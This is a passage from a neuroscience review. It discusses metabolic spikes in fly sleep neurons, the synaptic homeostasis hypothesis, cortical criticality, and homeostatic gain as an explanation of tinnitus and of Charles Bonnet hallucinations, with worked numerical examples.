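- Extra uncoupling proteins let protons flow back without making ATP, so more electrons could move along the chain. The flies slept less.
- A light-driven pump filled the proton gradient without using electrons from food, which left those electrons surplus to demand. The flies slept more.

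The light-driven pump is especially informative because it increased the mismatch directly, without keeping the flies awake. Together the results are good evidence that these neurons respond to a surplus of electrons relative to ATP demand, the condition that metabolic spikes would relieve.

Sleep loss broke the neurons' mitochondria into smaller pieces. Alternative oxidase prevented this, and so did raising the neurons' voltage throughout the sleepless night, which Sarnataro and colleagues did with a heat-sensitive channel. But Hasenhuetl and colleagues found that the same channel did not induce sleep, perhaps because a constantly raised voltage can block spikes. Using ATP to pump ions back out may have protected the mitochondria, whether or not the cells were spiking.

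Even if spikes protect these neurons, most other neurons may not behave the same way. The sleep neurons are unusual because they are inhibited during waking, when the fly eats and fuel is plentiful. Sarnataro and colleagues found changes in mitochondrial genes in these neurons after sleep loss, but not in a combined analysis of 12,850 other brain cells. They suggest that electrons leak in many neurons but leak more in the sleep neurons, which therefore act as an early warning. In The Scientist's *Animals Sleep Because Electrons Leak*, Gero Miesenböck, who led the fly work, said that he expects the same in mammals but that it still "needs to be proven".

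Rorsman and colleagues found that sleep loss changed 51 of 380 membrane fats more than twofold, and that the changes were similar across the brain. If sleep lets the brain repair this damage, the neurons that cause sleep protect many other cells as well as themselves.

### Predictions and the evidence so far

Chintaluri and Vogels collected no new data, and they say that raised ROS at low ATP consumption had been observed only in cell types other than neurons. For the fly's sleep neurons, the later ATP measurements make low consumption a credible cause of the extra ROS. For neurons in general, the central assumption that low ATP consumption raises ROS still needs a direct test.

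The Purkinje cells of the cerebellum fire continuously without input, so Chintaluri and Vogels propose silencing them with an injected current. If the spontaneous spikes are protective, ATP and ROS should rise and the cells should die sooner. The fly results fit the prediction about ATP, which rose when the sleep neurons were inhibited. However, cultured neurons survive for days without spikes in TTX, which seems to contradict the theory. Chintaluri and Vogels warn that TTX may itself react with ROS, which would make such experiments hard to interpret. That is possible, but it would also make the theory harder to disprove, because TTX is the most common way of silencing neurons.

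Their other predictions concern neurons with plenty of ATP. Reducing the supply of electrons to the chain, for example by blocking DHODH, should lower firing. Chintaluri and Vogels point out that Styr and colleagues had already found this in hippocampal cultures. This only partly supports their hypothesis, because weaker synapses could also explain the lower firing, and because those cultures took two days to recover from baclofen, much longer than metabolic spikes should need.

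Stalling the electrons further should raise firing. Two proposed ways to do this are limiting oxygen and blocking the mitochondrial calcium uniporter, because calcium entering the mitochondria would help each spike relieve the stall. The IGF-1 receptor experiments fit this prediction poorly, because neurons without the receptor took up less calcium into their mitochondria but did not fire more. Those neurons still had working uniporters, though, so the prediction could still hold when the uniporter is blocked completely.

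*Reverse electron transfer at mitochondrial complex I restrains dopaminergic neuron activity* (Rosa, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence in the opposite direction. The researchers put alternative oxidase into the dopamine neurons that keep flies awake. Alternative oxidase drains surplus electrons, so it should have reduced the need for metabolic spikes. Instead, calcium in the cells rose, which suggests that they were more active, and the flies slept less. Partly disabling the first protein complex in the electron chain had the same effects. The researchers infer that electrons flowing backwards through that complex normally restrain these neurons.

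The preprint doesn't refute the theory. Rosa and colleagues measured calcium, not spikes, and only inferred the backward flow. They also didn't give the cells extra ATP, which a test of Chintaluri and Vogels' predictions would require. Neurons with different channels could respond differently to the same energy state, and Chintaluri and Vogels expect exceptions, including neurons that never have an energy surplus. But if a surplus of electrons makes the fly's sleep neurons fire more and its dopamine neurons fire less, firing can't be a general remedy for it. The dopamine neurons would use less ATP just when the theory requires them to use more.

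## Sleep and the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis

Sleep may protect mitochondria in some of the fly's neurons, but the best-known theory of what it does for neurons, the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, concerns synapses. Tononi and Cirelli, the University of Wisconsin sleep researchers who proposed it, call sleep "the price we pay for plasticity" in *Time to Be SHY?* (2012). According to their hypothesis, learning during waking strengthens synapses on balance, and sleep weakens them again.

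Stronger synapses use more energy because they pass more current. They are also larger and need more receptors and other proteins. *Sleep-Dependent Synaptic Down-Selection (I)* argues that a neuron could not sustain a steady increase in synaptic strength because it would need too much energy, space and supplies.

Strengthening synapses can also make a neuron less selective. Suppose a neuron fires when its input reaches 10 units. After a day of learning, a familiar pattern delivers 16 units and a chance combination of inputs delivers 11, so the neuron fires for both. If sleep weakens every synapse by 20%, the ratio between the two stays the same, but they now deliver 12.8 and 8.8 units, so the neuron fires only for the familiar pattern.

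These problems arise only if waking strengthens synapses more than it weakens them. De Vivo, Bellesi and colleagues (2017) explain why they expect this in *Ultrastructural evidence for synaptic scaling across the wake/sleep cycle*. Cortical neurons fire sparsely, so a neuron that detects a new coincidence in its inputs can signal it across the brain only if the relevant connections get stronger. They argue that weakening is better left to sleep, because spontaneous activity can then sample all memories more evenly than a waking brain, where the current surroundings determine which memories are reactivated.

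The proposed weakening is selective. In the model of *Sleep-Dependent Synaptic Down-Selection (II)*, neurons reactivate memories during sleep, and this activity determines which synapses weaken. The synapses that strengthened most during waking should weaken least. A rival account holds that replaying memories during sleep strengthens the synapses that store them. The modellers object that this could create false memories.

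Frank (2012), in *Erasing Synapses in Sleep*, objects that the hypothesis's mechanisms are mysterious. Tononi and Cirelli reply that their hypothesis is about the function of sleep, not a specific mechanism. That is fair, but it means the main thing to test is the net change in synaptic strength.

### Synapses after sleep and after waking

De Vivo and colleagues measured that change by comparing three groups of four mice. One group had slept for most of the first seven hours of the light phase, when mice normally sleep. The researchers kept the second group awake through those hours by giving them new objects. The third group had stayed awake on its own for most of the first seven hours of darkness. Using both waking groups helped separate the effect of sleep from those of stress and time of day.

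Annotators traced 6,920 synapses in electron microscope images of the motor and somatosensory cortex without knowing which group each mouse belonged to. They measured the area of contact between the sending cell and the spine, which is larger in stronger synapses. After sleep, this area was 18.9% smaller than after spontaneous waking and 17.5% smaller than after enforced waking. Synapse density and the diameters of dendrites and mitochondria did not differ between groups, so general tissue shrinkage can't explain the result.

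Excitatory currents account for 57% of grey matter's signalling energy. If sleep shrank them as much as it shrinks the contact areas, and firing stayed the same, it would reduce that energy use by about a tenth. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (Tonielli, Lupo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar saving in a simulated network. After a sleep-like phase, the network fired less, its synapses were weaker and its estimated energy use fell, yet it classified images more accurately. This shows that the energy argument can work in a model, but not how much energy a sleeping animal saves.

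In the best-fitting model, most synapses shrank in proportion to their size, while a minority, mainly large ones, were less likely to shrink. When de Vivo and colleagues split the synapses by size, the smaller 80% had shrunk by about 12% and the largest 20% had hardly changed.

That split is weaker evidence of selectivity than it looks. The average for all synapses fell by more than the average in either size class, which suggests that the sleeping mice had fewer synapses in the large class. If the cut-off were 10 units, for example, a synapse that shrank from 11 to 9 would leave the large class without lowering that class's average. Comparing spines by their contents avoids this problem. Spines containing the compartments that recycle membrane and receptors were 21 to 25% smaller in contact area after sleep, while those without them differed by only about 3%.

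In the same issue of *Science*, Diering, Nirujogi and colleagues reported that synapses in the mouse forebrain contained fewer of the AMPA receptor subunits GluA1 and GluA2 during the sleep phase (*Homer1a drives homeostatic scaling-down of excitatory synapses during sleep*). R&D World's *Sleep deprivation hampers ability to form new memories* gives the drop as 20%. Diering's team also tracked 383 spines in living mice, of which 221 lost GluA1 and 162 gained it between the waking and sleeping phases.

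Spines that had the most GluA1 during waking lost the most, which seems to contradict the sparing of large synapses. Some of this could be regression to the mean, since spines chosen for a high reading tend to measure lower the next time, and those chosen for a low reading tend to measure higher. Combined with a general decline, this would produce a large drop in the high group and little change in the low group, as Diering and colleagues observed. *Net decrease in spine surface GluA1-containing AMPA receptors* better supports selective weakening. In adult mice, sleep lowered GluA1 overall, but the spines that had gained the most during learning kept a relative advantage.

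The loss of receptors depended on a protein called Homer1a and did not occur in mice without it. Neurons make Homer1a during waking, but noradrenaline, a chemical signal associated with alertness, limits its entry into synapses. Homer1a enters the synapses as noradrenaline falls and adenosine, which promotes sleepiness, builds up. It then alters signalling there, and the cell removes AMPA receptors. Since cultured neurons also need Homer1a to scale down, this work supplies part of the mechanism that Frank found missing.

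One result fits the hypothesis less well. When Diering and colleagues kept mice awake for four hours of their usual sleeping time, synaptic Homer1a increased and AMPA receptor levels were the same as in sleeping mice. If prolonged waking can start the weakening of synapses, the trigger is the need for sleep rather than sleep itself. This is hard to reconcile with de Vivo and colleagues' finding that synaptic contacts were larger after enforced waking.

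### Counting synapses in living fish

Repeated measurements of whole neurons gave similar results. In *Sleep pressure modulates single-neuron synapse number in zebrafish*, Suppermpool, Lyons and colleagues (2024) labelled the excitatory synapses of single neurons in the tectum, a visual area of the brain, in zebrafish larvae. The neurons averaged 137 synapses at the start of the day, 153 near its end and 146 after the night. Individual neurons gained an average of 14.4% during the day and lost an average of 1.9% at night, so they lost only part of what they had gained.

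These averages combine opposite patterns. One type of neuron gained 15.3 synapses during the day and lost 17.7 at night, while many neurons of another type gained synapses at night.

Keeping larvae awake for the first four hours of the night made their neurons gain 2.8 synapses an hour, while neurons in undisturbed larvae lost 1.7 an hour. When the deprived larvae slept, their neurons lost 2.2 an hour. In undisturbed larvae, the loss stopped in the second half of the night.

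Suppermpool and colleagues also used drugs to make larvae sleep during the day, when they had little need for it. Melatonin and clonidine, which reduces noradrenaline release, each increased sleep, but the neurons kept gaining synapses, so sleep alone was not enough to remove them. The neurons lost synapses only when the larvae received clonidine together with a drug that mimics adenosine. Low noradrenaline and high adenosine also bring Homer1a into synapses in mice.

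### Stable and strengthening synapses

Cary and Turrigiano (2021), in *Stability of neocortical synapses across sleep and wake states*, found no general weakening of synapses during sleep. They used a computer to track in real time whether young rats were asleep or awake, waited until each rat had been mostly asleep or mostly awake for four hours, and then took brain slices. Average miniature currents did not differ significantly between sleep and waking in either the visual or the prefrontal cortex.

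They also put a light-sensitive channel into the neurons that carry visual signals from the thalamus to the cortex, and measured the cortex's response to flashes of light in living rats. Responses were larger in non-REM sleep than in active waking, but this difference appeared as soon as the state changed. Within each state, responses did not change progressively over mostly-asleep periods of up to 4.75 hours or mostly-awake periods of up to 12.5 hours.

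Cary and Turrigiano say that their method can detect changes in miniature currents of less than 10%, so it should have detected an 18% loss in these cells. Their rats were 25 to 31 days old and the mice in *Effects of sleep and waking on the synaptic ultrastructure* were one month old, so age does not obviously explain the conflict with the electron microscopy. But the studies examined different cortical areas, the mice slept for longer, and the electron microscopy measured contact area, which is only a proxy for current. Sleep may weaken synapses in some cortical areas but not others.

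Other studies suggest that sleep can strengthen synapses. *Homeostatic Changes in GABA and Glutamate Receptors on Excitatory Cortical Neurons* describes how covering one eye in kittens made the visual cortex more responsive to the other eye. This shift required slow-wave sleep and involved stronger glutamate transmission. *Sleep differentially modulates synaptic vesicle protein 2A and spine density* adds that the two sides of the synapse may change in opposite directions. In mice, spine density fell over the sleep period while a protein in the sending terminals increased.

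Tononi and Cirelli's hypothesis allows some synapses to strengthen during sleep, so the kitten results do not refute it. The stable synapses in Cary and Turrigiano's rats are harder to reconcile with it, because it predicts net weakening across the brain.

### Sleep and waking as gates

The eye-closure experiments in rats suggest a narrower role for sleep. Closing one eye lowered the neurons' firing rates, and Hengen and colleagues found that the rates recovered during waking but not during sleep. Reopening the eye raised the rates, and Torrado Pacheco and colleagues found that they came back down during sleep but not during waking.

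These corrections match the hypothesis in direction, upward in waking and downward in sleep. But the hypothesis attributes the strengthening in waking to learning, not to homeostatic correction. Both corrections also followed a disturbance, so they don't show that firing or synaptic strength rises and falls every day.

In the controller described earlier, waking would allow the gain to rise when the rate is below the set point, and sleep would allow it to fall when the rate is above. Suppose the set point is 5 Hz. A neuron firing at 7 Hz at bedtime slows towards 5 Hz overnight. One firing at 3 Hz does not start to speed up towards 5 Hz until morning, and one already at 5 Hz does not change in either state.

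If sleep is when neurons can correct excess activity, they don't need to weaken their synapses every night. This could explain why synapses were stable in Cary and Turrigiano's rats, if most of the neurons were already near their set points. Synapses could still be weaker after sleep in areas where learning had pushed many neurons above their set points.

### Is the regulated quantity a state of the network?

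Another proposal is that the brain regulates how close its networks are to a critical state, the boundary between activity that dies out and activity that grows without limit. If each spike triggers an average of σ further spikes, and σ is below 1, one spike leads to an average total of 1/(1 − σ) spikes, including itself. That total is 2 when σ is 0.5, 10 when σ is 0.9, and 100 when σ is 0.99. At σ = 1, the critical point, the expected total has no limit. Near this point, spikes occur in avalanches of widely varying size, and models suggest that networks can store and transmit more information.

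A steady firing rate does not guarantee that a network is near criticality. If outside input makes each neuron fire h spikes a second, its total rate is r = h/(1 − σ). The total is 5 Hz when h is 2.5 Hz and σ is 0.5, but also when h is 0.5 Hz and σ is 0.9. However, if outside input is very weak, neurons that regulate only their rate will still end up near criticality, because with an h of 0.05 Hz they need a σ of 0.99 to reach 5 Hz.

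Ma, Turrigiano and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical circuit dynamics are homeostatically tuned to criticality in vivo*, found evidence that criticality is more than a by-product of firing rate homeostasis. Closing one eye moved the rat's visual cortex away from criticality. The cortex returned to it within about two days, more than 30 hours before firing rates began their homeostatic recovery. Based on models, the researchers suspected that changes in inhibition were responsible.

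In *Sleep restores an optimal computational regime in cortical networks*, Xu, Schneider and colleagues (2024) recorded from rats for 10 to 14 days and found that waking gradually moved cortical activity away from criticality and sleep moved it back. Distance from criticality also predicted later sleep and waking better than slow-wave activity did.

This is good evidence that criticality recovers during sleep, but weaker evidence that anything in the brain senses and regulates it. An individual neuron has no obvious way to measure σ, and avalanches can have other causes. The finding is also compatible with the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, because weakening excitatory synapses would be one way to lower a σ that had risen during waking.

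A network can also be metastable, meaning its regions repeatedly synchronize and desynchronize without settling into one pattern. In *Metastable dynamics emerge from local excitatory–inhibitory homeostasis in the cortex at rest*, Páscoa dos Santos and Verschure (2025) measured synchrony on a scale from 0 to 1 and defined metastability as its standard deviation over time. A network that spends half its time at 0.3 and half at 0.7 has a metastability of 0.2, while one that stays at 0.5 has the same average synchrony but a metastability of zero.

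Researchers simulated 78 regions of the human cortex, each with an excitatory and an inhibitory population, and compared the results with brain scans of 99 resting people. The scans gave an average synchrony of 0.537 and a metastability of 0.194. When the model kept each region's firing at a target rate by adjusting only inhibitory synapses, the figures were 0.203 and 0.100. When it could adjust excitatory synapses, inhibitory synapses and intrinsic excitability, they were 0.580 and 0.191. Of the combinations tested, only this one matched both measurements.

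Each region in the model has its own target rate, but none regulates metastability. The changing patterns arise from the connections between regions. Páscoa dos Santos and Verschure calculated the balanced settings in advance, without simulating how a brain would reach them, and chose the target rate and the overall strength of the connections to fit the scans. The model therefore shows that local balance is compatible with metastable activity, but not that homeostasis alone would produce it or that sleep would restore it.

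### Slow waves and the loss of consciousness

In deep non-REM sleep, cortical neurons switch together between firing and silence about once a second or less. This produces slow waves in scalp recordings. The waves are largest after a long time awake and shrink as sleep continues. Tononi and Cirelli's hypothesis attributes this shrinkage to synapses weakening during sleep, since strongly connected neurons should switch in closer synchrony. Synaptic homeostasis would have some bearing on experience if slow waves also interrupt communication in the cortex and that interruption removes consciousness.

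The link between synaptic strength and slow waves is the least secure part of this argument. In the simulation by Tonielli and colleagues, periods of firing became less frequent as sleep-like activity weakened the synapses. But in Cary and Turrigiano's rats, slow waves declined normally even though synapses did not weaken, and the size of the decline did not correlate with the size of miniature currents.

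The evidence that communication breaks down is stronger. In *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep*, Massimini, Ferrarelli and colleagues (2005) stimulated one spot on the cortex with a magnetic pulse and recorded the response across the scalp. In waking people, the response spread to distant connected areas. In non-REM sleep, the initial response was stronger but faded quickly and did not spread. Slow waves probably explain this, because neurons that fall silent after responding cannot pass the activity on. The experiment does not prove that explanation, since noradrenaline and other chemical signals also change during sleep.

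Dream reports can help test whether this breakdown goes with a loss of consciousness. People woken from non-REM sleep often report a dream and sometimes report no experience, so non-REM sleep does not always abolish consciousness. In *The neural correlates of dreaming*, Siclari, Baird and colleagues (2017) woke people repeatedly and asked what they had just been experiencing. The back of the cortex showed less slow activity before reports of dreams than before reports of no experience, in both non-REM and REM sleep.

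The same difference appeared when people were sure they had been dreaming but could not recall the content, so forgetting is less likely to explain the whole pattern, though it could explain some reports of no experience. Local slow waves therefore seem to be a better sign of lost consciousness than the stage of sleep. The experiment did not manipulate these waves, so they may not cause the loss of consciousness.

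Even if slow waves remove consciousness, synaptic strength changes too slowly to switch it on and off. According to Tononi and Cirelli, synapses are near their strongest both just before sleep, when a person is conscious, and early in the first deep sleep, when they may have no experience. An alarm can restore consciousness within seconds, but synapses take hours to weaken. Faster changes, such as those in noradrenaline, must cause the switch, and synaptic strength could at most affect the size of the slow waves once sleep has begun.

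## Phantom sounds and images after sensory loss

Homeostatic plasticity may also affect what a conscious person hears and sees. The most studied example is tinnitus, a ringing or humming with no outside source. Tinnitus often follows damage to the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that turns sound into nerve signals. This is puzzling because the damage makes the auditory nerve less active.

Schaette and Kempter (2006), in *Development of tinnitus-related neuronal hyperactivity through homeostatic plasticity after hearing loss*, draw on recordings from animals with ears damaged by loud noise. Neurons in the dorsal cochlear nucleus, one of the first brain areas to receive signals from the auditory nerve, fired more in silence than before the damage. The increase was absent after two days and fully developed after five, roughly the time homeostatic plasticity needs. Schaette and Kempter propose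 that these neurons turn up their gain to make up for the lost input, and that this also amplifies their firing in silence.

### How a quieter nerve could produce a sound

Suppose the auditory nerve fires at 10 Hz in quiet and 50 Hz during sound, and sound is audible half the time. The nerve's average rate is 30 Hz, and a brainstem neuron with a gain of 1 fires at the same rates. Damage then makes the ear less sensitive, so sound is audible only a quarter of the time, and the nerve's average falls to 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 50 = 20 Hz. The brainstem neuron raises its gain to 1.5 to restore its own average to 30 Hz. It now fires at 15 Hz in quiet instead of 10, and the person may hear the extra spikes as a sound.

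This happens only if damage lowers the nerve's average rate by a larger proportion than its rate in quiet. If the rates in quiet and during sound both fell by a third, to 6.7 and 33.3 Hz, the average would also be 20 Hz, but a gain of 1.5 would restore the original 10 and 50 Hz.

The two cases correspond to the loss of two kinds of sensory cell. Outer hair cells amplify faint sounds, and losing them mainly makes the ear less sensitive. Inner hair cells drive the auditory nerve, and losing them weakens all its signals. In Schaette and Kempter's full model, losing 66% of the outer hair cells lowered the brainstem neuron's mean rate from 130 to 92 Hz. A gain of 1.54 restored the mean but raised firing in silence from 50 to 76 Hz. When 30% of the inner hair cells were lost instead, a gain of 1.43 restored normal firing completely.

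The gain also amplifies input from other senses. Suppose the neuron also receives a constant 5 Hz from touch, which its threshold normally cancels by subtracting 5 Hz. If damage cuts the nerve's rates to a quarter, 2.5 Hz in quiet and 12.5 Hz during sound, the neuron needs a gain of 2.8 to restore its average. It then fires at 2.8 × (2.5 + 5) − 5 = 16 Hz in quiet and 44 Hz during sound. Its firing in quiet has risen, although the difference between quiet and sound has shrunk from 40 to 28 Hz.

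The model suggests that noise just loud enough for the damaged ear to detect could treat phantom sounds by raising the nerve's average firing rate, which would lower the gain. In the simulation, noise 1.5 to 4 dB above the hearing threshold in the damaged range removed the peak of excess firing. Ordinary white noise at 40 dB only masked the peak, and when the noise stopped, the peak stood out more than before.

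The model fits some animals less well. In cats, noise damage did not significantly raise firing in the dorsal cochlear nucleus. In *Development of hyperactivity after hearing loss in a computational model*, Schaette and Kempter (2008) suggest this could be because cats' neurons there respond to sound differently. Destroying this nucleus also doesn't seem to remove the behavioural signs of tinnitus. Schaette and Kempter reply that the loss would deprive the next stage of the pathway of input, which could then raise its own gain.

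### A week with one ear plugged

If the model is right, reduced input should cause phantom sounds even in a healthy ear. In *Reversible Induction of Phantom Auditory Sensations through Simulated Unilateral Hearing Loss* (Schaette, Turtle and Munro, 2012), 18 volunteers with normal hearing wore a silicone plug in one ear for seven days. The plugs blocked high frequencies most, by more than 30 dB at 3 and 4 kHz.

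Fourteen of the volunteers heard phantom sounds during the week, and 11 still heard them on the seventh day. Those 11 rated tones of 8 and 12 kHz as most like what they heard, roughly the range the plug affected most. Four people still noticed a sound at the end of the day they removed the plug, and one did the next day, but nobody did a week after removal.

This is good evidence that the plug caused the sounds, although there was no control group and the volunteers knew in advance that they might hear something. It is weaker evidence for homeostatic plasticity. People in a soundproof room hear similar sounds after several minutes, which is much too soon for a slow change in gain. The plug might have let people notice activity that everyday sound covers up. Schaette and colleagues object that a plug does not change the nerve's firing in silence, so something in the brain must still change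 before a person hears it. But any such change in the soundproof room happens within minutes, and the same change could have happened with the plug in.

How quickly the sounds fade could help decide between these explanations. When the plug comes out, the nerve's signals return to normal immediately, but a raised gain would take hours or days to fall. Until then, the neuron in the example would still fire at 15 Hz in quiet. The people who kept noticing a sound fit this prediction. For the others, everyday noise may have masked a lingering phantom, which researchers could check by having people listen in silence just after removing the plug.

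Results in rats conflict. *Insult-induced adaptive plasticity of the auditory system* describes one experiment in which an earplug produced signs of tinnitus and another in which it did not affect how well rats detected sounds.

The model also predicts extra firing in everyone who wears a plug, yet four volunteers heard no phantom sound. Schaette and colleagues suggest that the thalamus can stop the extra activity from reaching awareness. If so, a change in gain in the brainstem is not enough to produce a phantom sound.

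### Does raised gain explain tinnitus?

Several experiments have found raised gain further along the auditory pathway. *Tinnitus and hyperacusis involve hyperactivity and enhanced connectivity* reports that salicylate, a drug that can cause tinnitus, cut the output of rats' cochleas by about 70% but enlarged responses in the auditory thalamus and cortex. In people with tinnitus, *Central Abnormalities in Idiopathic Tinnitus With Mild Hearing Loss* found a larger early response to sound in the cortex. *Revealing Pathological Auditory Central Inhibition in Tinnitus* found that noise in one ear, which normally weakens the cortex's response to sounds in the other, had little effect on that response in listeners with tinnitus. This suggests weaker inhibition, which would raise the gain.

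However, a larger response to real sounds might explain hyperacusis, in which ordinary sounds seem too loud, rather than tinnitus. Many people have both. *Co-occurrence of Hyperacusis Accelerates With Tinnitus Burden Over Time* found enhanced brainstem responses in people with both conditions, but reduced and delayed responses in people with tinnitus alone. A meta-analysis, *Detecting Noise-Induced Cochlear Synaptopathy by Auditory Brainstem Response in Tinnitus Patients*, found conflicting results on gain, and few of its studies had measured hyperacusis. Some researchers even argue that tinnitus occurs when the brain fails to raise its gain, but *Reduced sound-evoked and resting-state BOLD fMRI connectivity in tinnitus* describes this view as not yet widely supported.

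The reduced responses count against the simplest gain model, in which neurons fire more both in quiet and in response to sound. They don't rule out the version with input from touch, in which firing in quiet rises while the response to sound shrinks. Even in that version, gain is higher relative to the input from the nerve, so researchers need to compare each person's brainstem response with the nerve's own response.

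Gain can also rise for reasons other than lost input. *Long-Term Moderate-Level Noise Exposure Caused Hyperexcitability in the Central Auditory System* found stronger responses in animals with undamaged cochleas. A homeostatic mechanism that held average firing steady should have lowered the gain during weeks of extra noise.

A rival theory holds that the brain regulates how well it detects sounds rather than how much its neurons fire. In *Stochastic Resonance Controlled Upregulation of Internal Noise after Hearing Loss*, Krauss, Tziridis and colleagues (2016) propose that hearing loss makes the auditory system add noise to its own signals. Suppose a neuron responds only when its input reaches 10, and a sound delivers 8. Adding noise that varies between −3 and +3 would let the sound cross the threshold some of the time. Tinnitus would be a side effect of this added noise.

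*Analysis of Audiometric Differences of Patients with and without Tinnitus* argues for this theory on the grounds that gain models don't make clear what the compensation is for. This criticism seems too harsh, since higher gain would help keep neurons in their useful range. Both theories predict more activity in silence after hearing loss, so finding it can't decide between them. *Astrocytes and Tinnitus* notes that some recent studies have linked tinnitus to changes in neural noise rather than a simple increase in gain, which slightly favours this theory over gain models.

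Tinnitus might instead result from learning. Schulze and Schilling (2026), in *A Unified Theory for the Development of Tinnitus Perception and Hyperacusis*, attribute both tinnitus and hyperacusis to associative plasticity in the dorsal cochlear nucleus, a process related to Hebb's rule. Their theory is based only on published data and still needs to be tested experimentally. On present evidence, homeostatic gain plausibly contributes to tinnitus but is probably not the whole cause in every patient.

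### Seeing things after losing sight

Hearing loss can also lead to phantom sounds with much more structure than a tone. In *Musical Hallucinosis*, Dobkin (2025) describes how he began to hear a men's choir singing "The Star-Spangled Banner" after he received a cochlear implant and lost his remaining hearing in that ear.

The visual counterpart is Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people who have lost some or all of their sight see things that aren't there. These may be patterns, faces, animals or whole scenes, and people usually know they aren't real. According to Reichert, Seriès and Storkey (2013), in *Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, about 11 to 15% of visually impaired people have complex hallucinations, such as seeing people or objects. Flashes and other simple hallucinations are more common. When people lose their sight suddenly, the hallucinations begin hours to days later.

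The leading explanation resembles the gain model of tinnitus. According to *Beyond Hyperexcitability*, a visual cortex that loses its input increases its spontaneous firing and changes the gain of its synapses. Reichert and colleagues asked whether this compensation could produce images of objects rather than random activity.

They used a deep Boltzmann machine, an artificial network that learns to generate images like the ones in its training set. Each of its units is either on or off, and the probability that it is on is

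P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(input + b)))

The input is the sum of the signals from connected units, each multiplied by the strength of its connection. The bias b sets how readily the unit turns on, much like a neuron's intrinsic excitability. The researchers trained the network on 60,000 images of either simple shapes or handwritten digits, then recorded each unit's average activity as its target. Finally they blanked the input and repeatedly changed each unit's bias according to the rule that Reichert, Series and Storkey, in *Hallucinations in Charles Bonnet Syndrome Induced by Homeostasis*, had introduced in an earlier version of the model:

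Δb = η(p − a)

This is integral control again, where p is the unit's target activity, a is its current average activity and η is the speed of correction. If a unit has a target of 0.20 but is on only 5% of the time, an η of 0.1 raises its bias by 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 in one step. If its input stayed the same, its bias would have to rise by about 1.56 in total to bring the unit back to 20%.

The rule did nothing else. Unlike synaptic scaling, it left every connection strength as it was, and each unit used only its own average.

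At first the network represented only the blank input, even as the homeostatic rule raised the units' biases to make them more active. Then shapes or digits appeared abruptly, and activity recovered faster. The researchers decoded these images by passing the state of an upper layer down through a copy of the network with the original biases, so the raised biases could not distort the result. The images had structure because the connections still favoured combinations of units that had been active together in training.

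The same rule helped when the input was damaged but not absent. In the earlier version, the researchers turned off each pixel with a probability of 65%. The match between the network's internal image and the original shape fell from 0.98 to 0.46, then rose to about 0.9 as the biases adapted. Hallucinations could be a side effect of a mechanism that normally protects perception.

The model reproduced several features of the syndrome. When the researchers blanked only the top half of the input, the hallucinated shapes stayed in that half, as some patients report. Patients also hallucinate more often when drowsy, a state in which the brain may release less acetylcholine. This transmitter is thought to favour sensory input over internally generated activity. When the researchers simulated this drop by weakening the signals from lower layers relative to those from higher ones, hallucinations appeared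 with smaller changes in bias.

These matches are only modest support, because the researchers built the model knowing which features they wanted to explain. A more surprising result came when they showed the network one unchanging image. Units that represented the image became less excitable, the others became more excitable, and eventually the network represented objects that were absent from its input. This suggests that a monotonous view could cause hallucinations without any loss of sight. Reichert and colleagues say that researchers have done little work on such effects since the 1960s.

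An older theory holds that sensory input normally suppresses stored images and that losing this input releases them. One patient's response to magnetic stimulation counts against this. Stimulation that suppressed the early visual areas temporarily stopped the patient's hallucinations, whereas under the theory it should have released more images. Switching off the first hidden layer of the adapted network also stopped its hallucinations.

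Simpler hallucinations may not depend on learned objects. According to *The neural basis of Charles Bonnet hallucinations*, the geometric patterns seen after damage to the centre of the retina arise from the layout of cells in early visual areas. Those hallucinations lasted only a few days, which the paper attributes to the brain filling in the gap. Hallucinations in the network stopped if it kept learning from blank images, because it learned to represent the blankness.

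### The content of experience and its existence

If these explanations are even partly right, homeostatic plasticity can change what a person hears or sees. *The Hallucinating Brain* (ffytche, 2013) reports that imaging largely supports Bonnet's idea that the same specialised parts of the brain serve both normal perception and hallucination. Homeostasis could then produce an image of a face by reactivating the neurons that normally represent faces.

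Phantom sounds may also depend on past experience. *Advances in Pharmacological Approaches to Tinnitus and Hyperacusis* notes that people born deaf rarely report tinnitus. They may not have it, or they may have the same internal activity but not recognise it as a sound because they have never known anything different. Reports alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

It is much less clear whether these cases help explain why there is experience at all. Reichert and colleagues do not claim that their network sees digits. They argue that the brain must generate detailed information about shape, colour and texture for a person to hallucinate an object, but they say this is not sufficient.

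Hallucinations can also have causes other than homeostatic plasticity. Epilepsy is thought to produce complex visual hallucinations by stimulating the visual association cortex directly, without a period of compensation for lost input. This suggests that the content of a hallucination depends on which neurons are active, regardless of how they became active.

Experience might still require neurons that regulate themselves. To test that, researchers would have to remove the regulation while keeping the brain's activity the same, and check whether the person was still conscious. Using an earplug doesn't test this, because it changes the activity and leaves the regulation in place.

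## Is neural signalling partly about the cell's own upkeep?

Researchers who study tinnitus usually treat the extra spikes that follow hearing loss as a side effect of regulation. On Chintaluri and Vogels' theory, some extra spikes are how a neuron regulates itself. If they are right, neurons sometimes fire for their own sake as well as to pass on their input. But saying that neural signalling is partly about the cell's upkeep could mean any of three things:

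- The causal claim: the cell's own condition causes some of its spikes.
- The function claim: some spikes have the function of maintaining the cell.
- The representation claim: spikes represent the cell's condition to whatever receives them.

The function claim needs more evidence than the causal claim, and the representation claim also needs evidence about a receiver. Low oil can make an engine knock, but the knocking doesn't have the function of protecting the engine. Sweating has the function of cooling the body, but it doesn't represent the body's temperature to anyone. A signal can also represent a condition without improving it, as a fuel gauge does.

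### What the biological cases support

Nearly every case supports a weak version of the causal claim, in which the cell's condition, including its calcium and mitochondria, affects how readily it fires in response to input. In the stronger version, the cell's condition starts the spike without any input. The evidence for that is indirect. Reactive oxygen species make the fly's sleep neurons fire more readily, but in the experiments a current still had to start the spikes.

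The sleep neurons are also the best evidence that signalling functions partly to maintain the cell. Surplus electrons lead to reactive oxygen species, which make these neurons more active, and raising the neurons' voltage protected their mitochondria. The motor neurons of fly larvae are evidence against the claim. When the fault was in the muscle's receptors, the neurons fired for longer, using more energy to keep the muscle contracting normally.

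Evidence that neural signals partly represent the cell's own upkeep has to include something that responds to those signals. The crab neurons that recovered their bursts alone in a dish can't support this claim, because nothing received their signals. The sleep neurons might, because their firing puts the fly to sleep.

### Servicing the code or keeping the cell alive

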